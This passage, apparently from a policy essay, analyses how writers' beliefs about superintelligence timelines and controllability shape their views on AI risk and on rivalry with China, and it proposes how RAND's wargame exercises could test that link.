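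The need to appear respectable limits which policies a group proposes, as well as which dangers it describes. Cass-Beggs and da Mota ignored political feasibility when they listed possible responses, because a crisis can quickly make an unthinkable policy acceptable, and they cite the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic as examples. A think tank that proposes only what ministers would accept this year may have little to offer them after such a crisis.

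### Beliefs about what AI will become

Writers' beliefs about AI explain their choice of main threat better than their professions do. The most important beliefs seem to be how soon AI will far exceed human level and how hard it will then be to control. Stokes differs from Cass-Beggs and da Mota on timing, so he writes about AGI and they write about superintelligence. Aschenbrenner also expects superintelligence soon after AGI, but he is more optimistic about control and focuses on rivalry with China.

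Predd and colleagues reported that the players in Two Moonshots split over first-mover advantage. That split fits this pattern, because all of them had heard the same briefing and were advising the same president.

Beliefs and careers influence each other. Someone who expects superintelligence in five years has a strong reason to work on AI safety, and someone who thinks armies will take decades to absorb AI may prefer a defence think tank. Each then spends years among colleagues who mostly agree. The two groups could therefore hold different beliefs because of how people choose jobs, how their workplaces change their views, or both. The authors' stated reasons don't show which effect is larger.

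RAND could investigate this difference in its own exercises by asking players, before the briefing, to write down how soon they expect superintelligence and how likely they think it is that developers can control it. RAND already knows the players' occupations. If these answers predicted players' advice on China much better than their occupations did, beliefs would be the stronger explanation. If analysts and AI researchers with the same expectations still gave different advice, training or institutional habit would probably explain more of the difference. RAND would need far more runs than it held of Two Moonshots to distinguish between these explanations.
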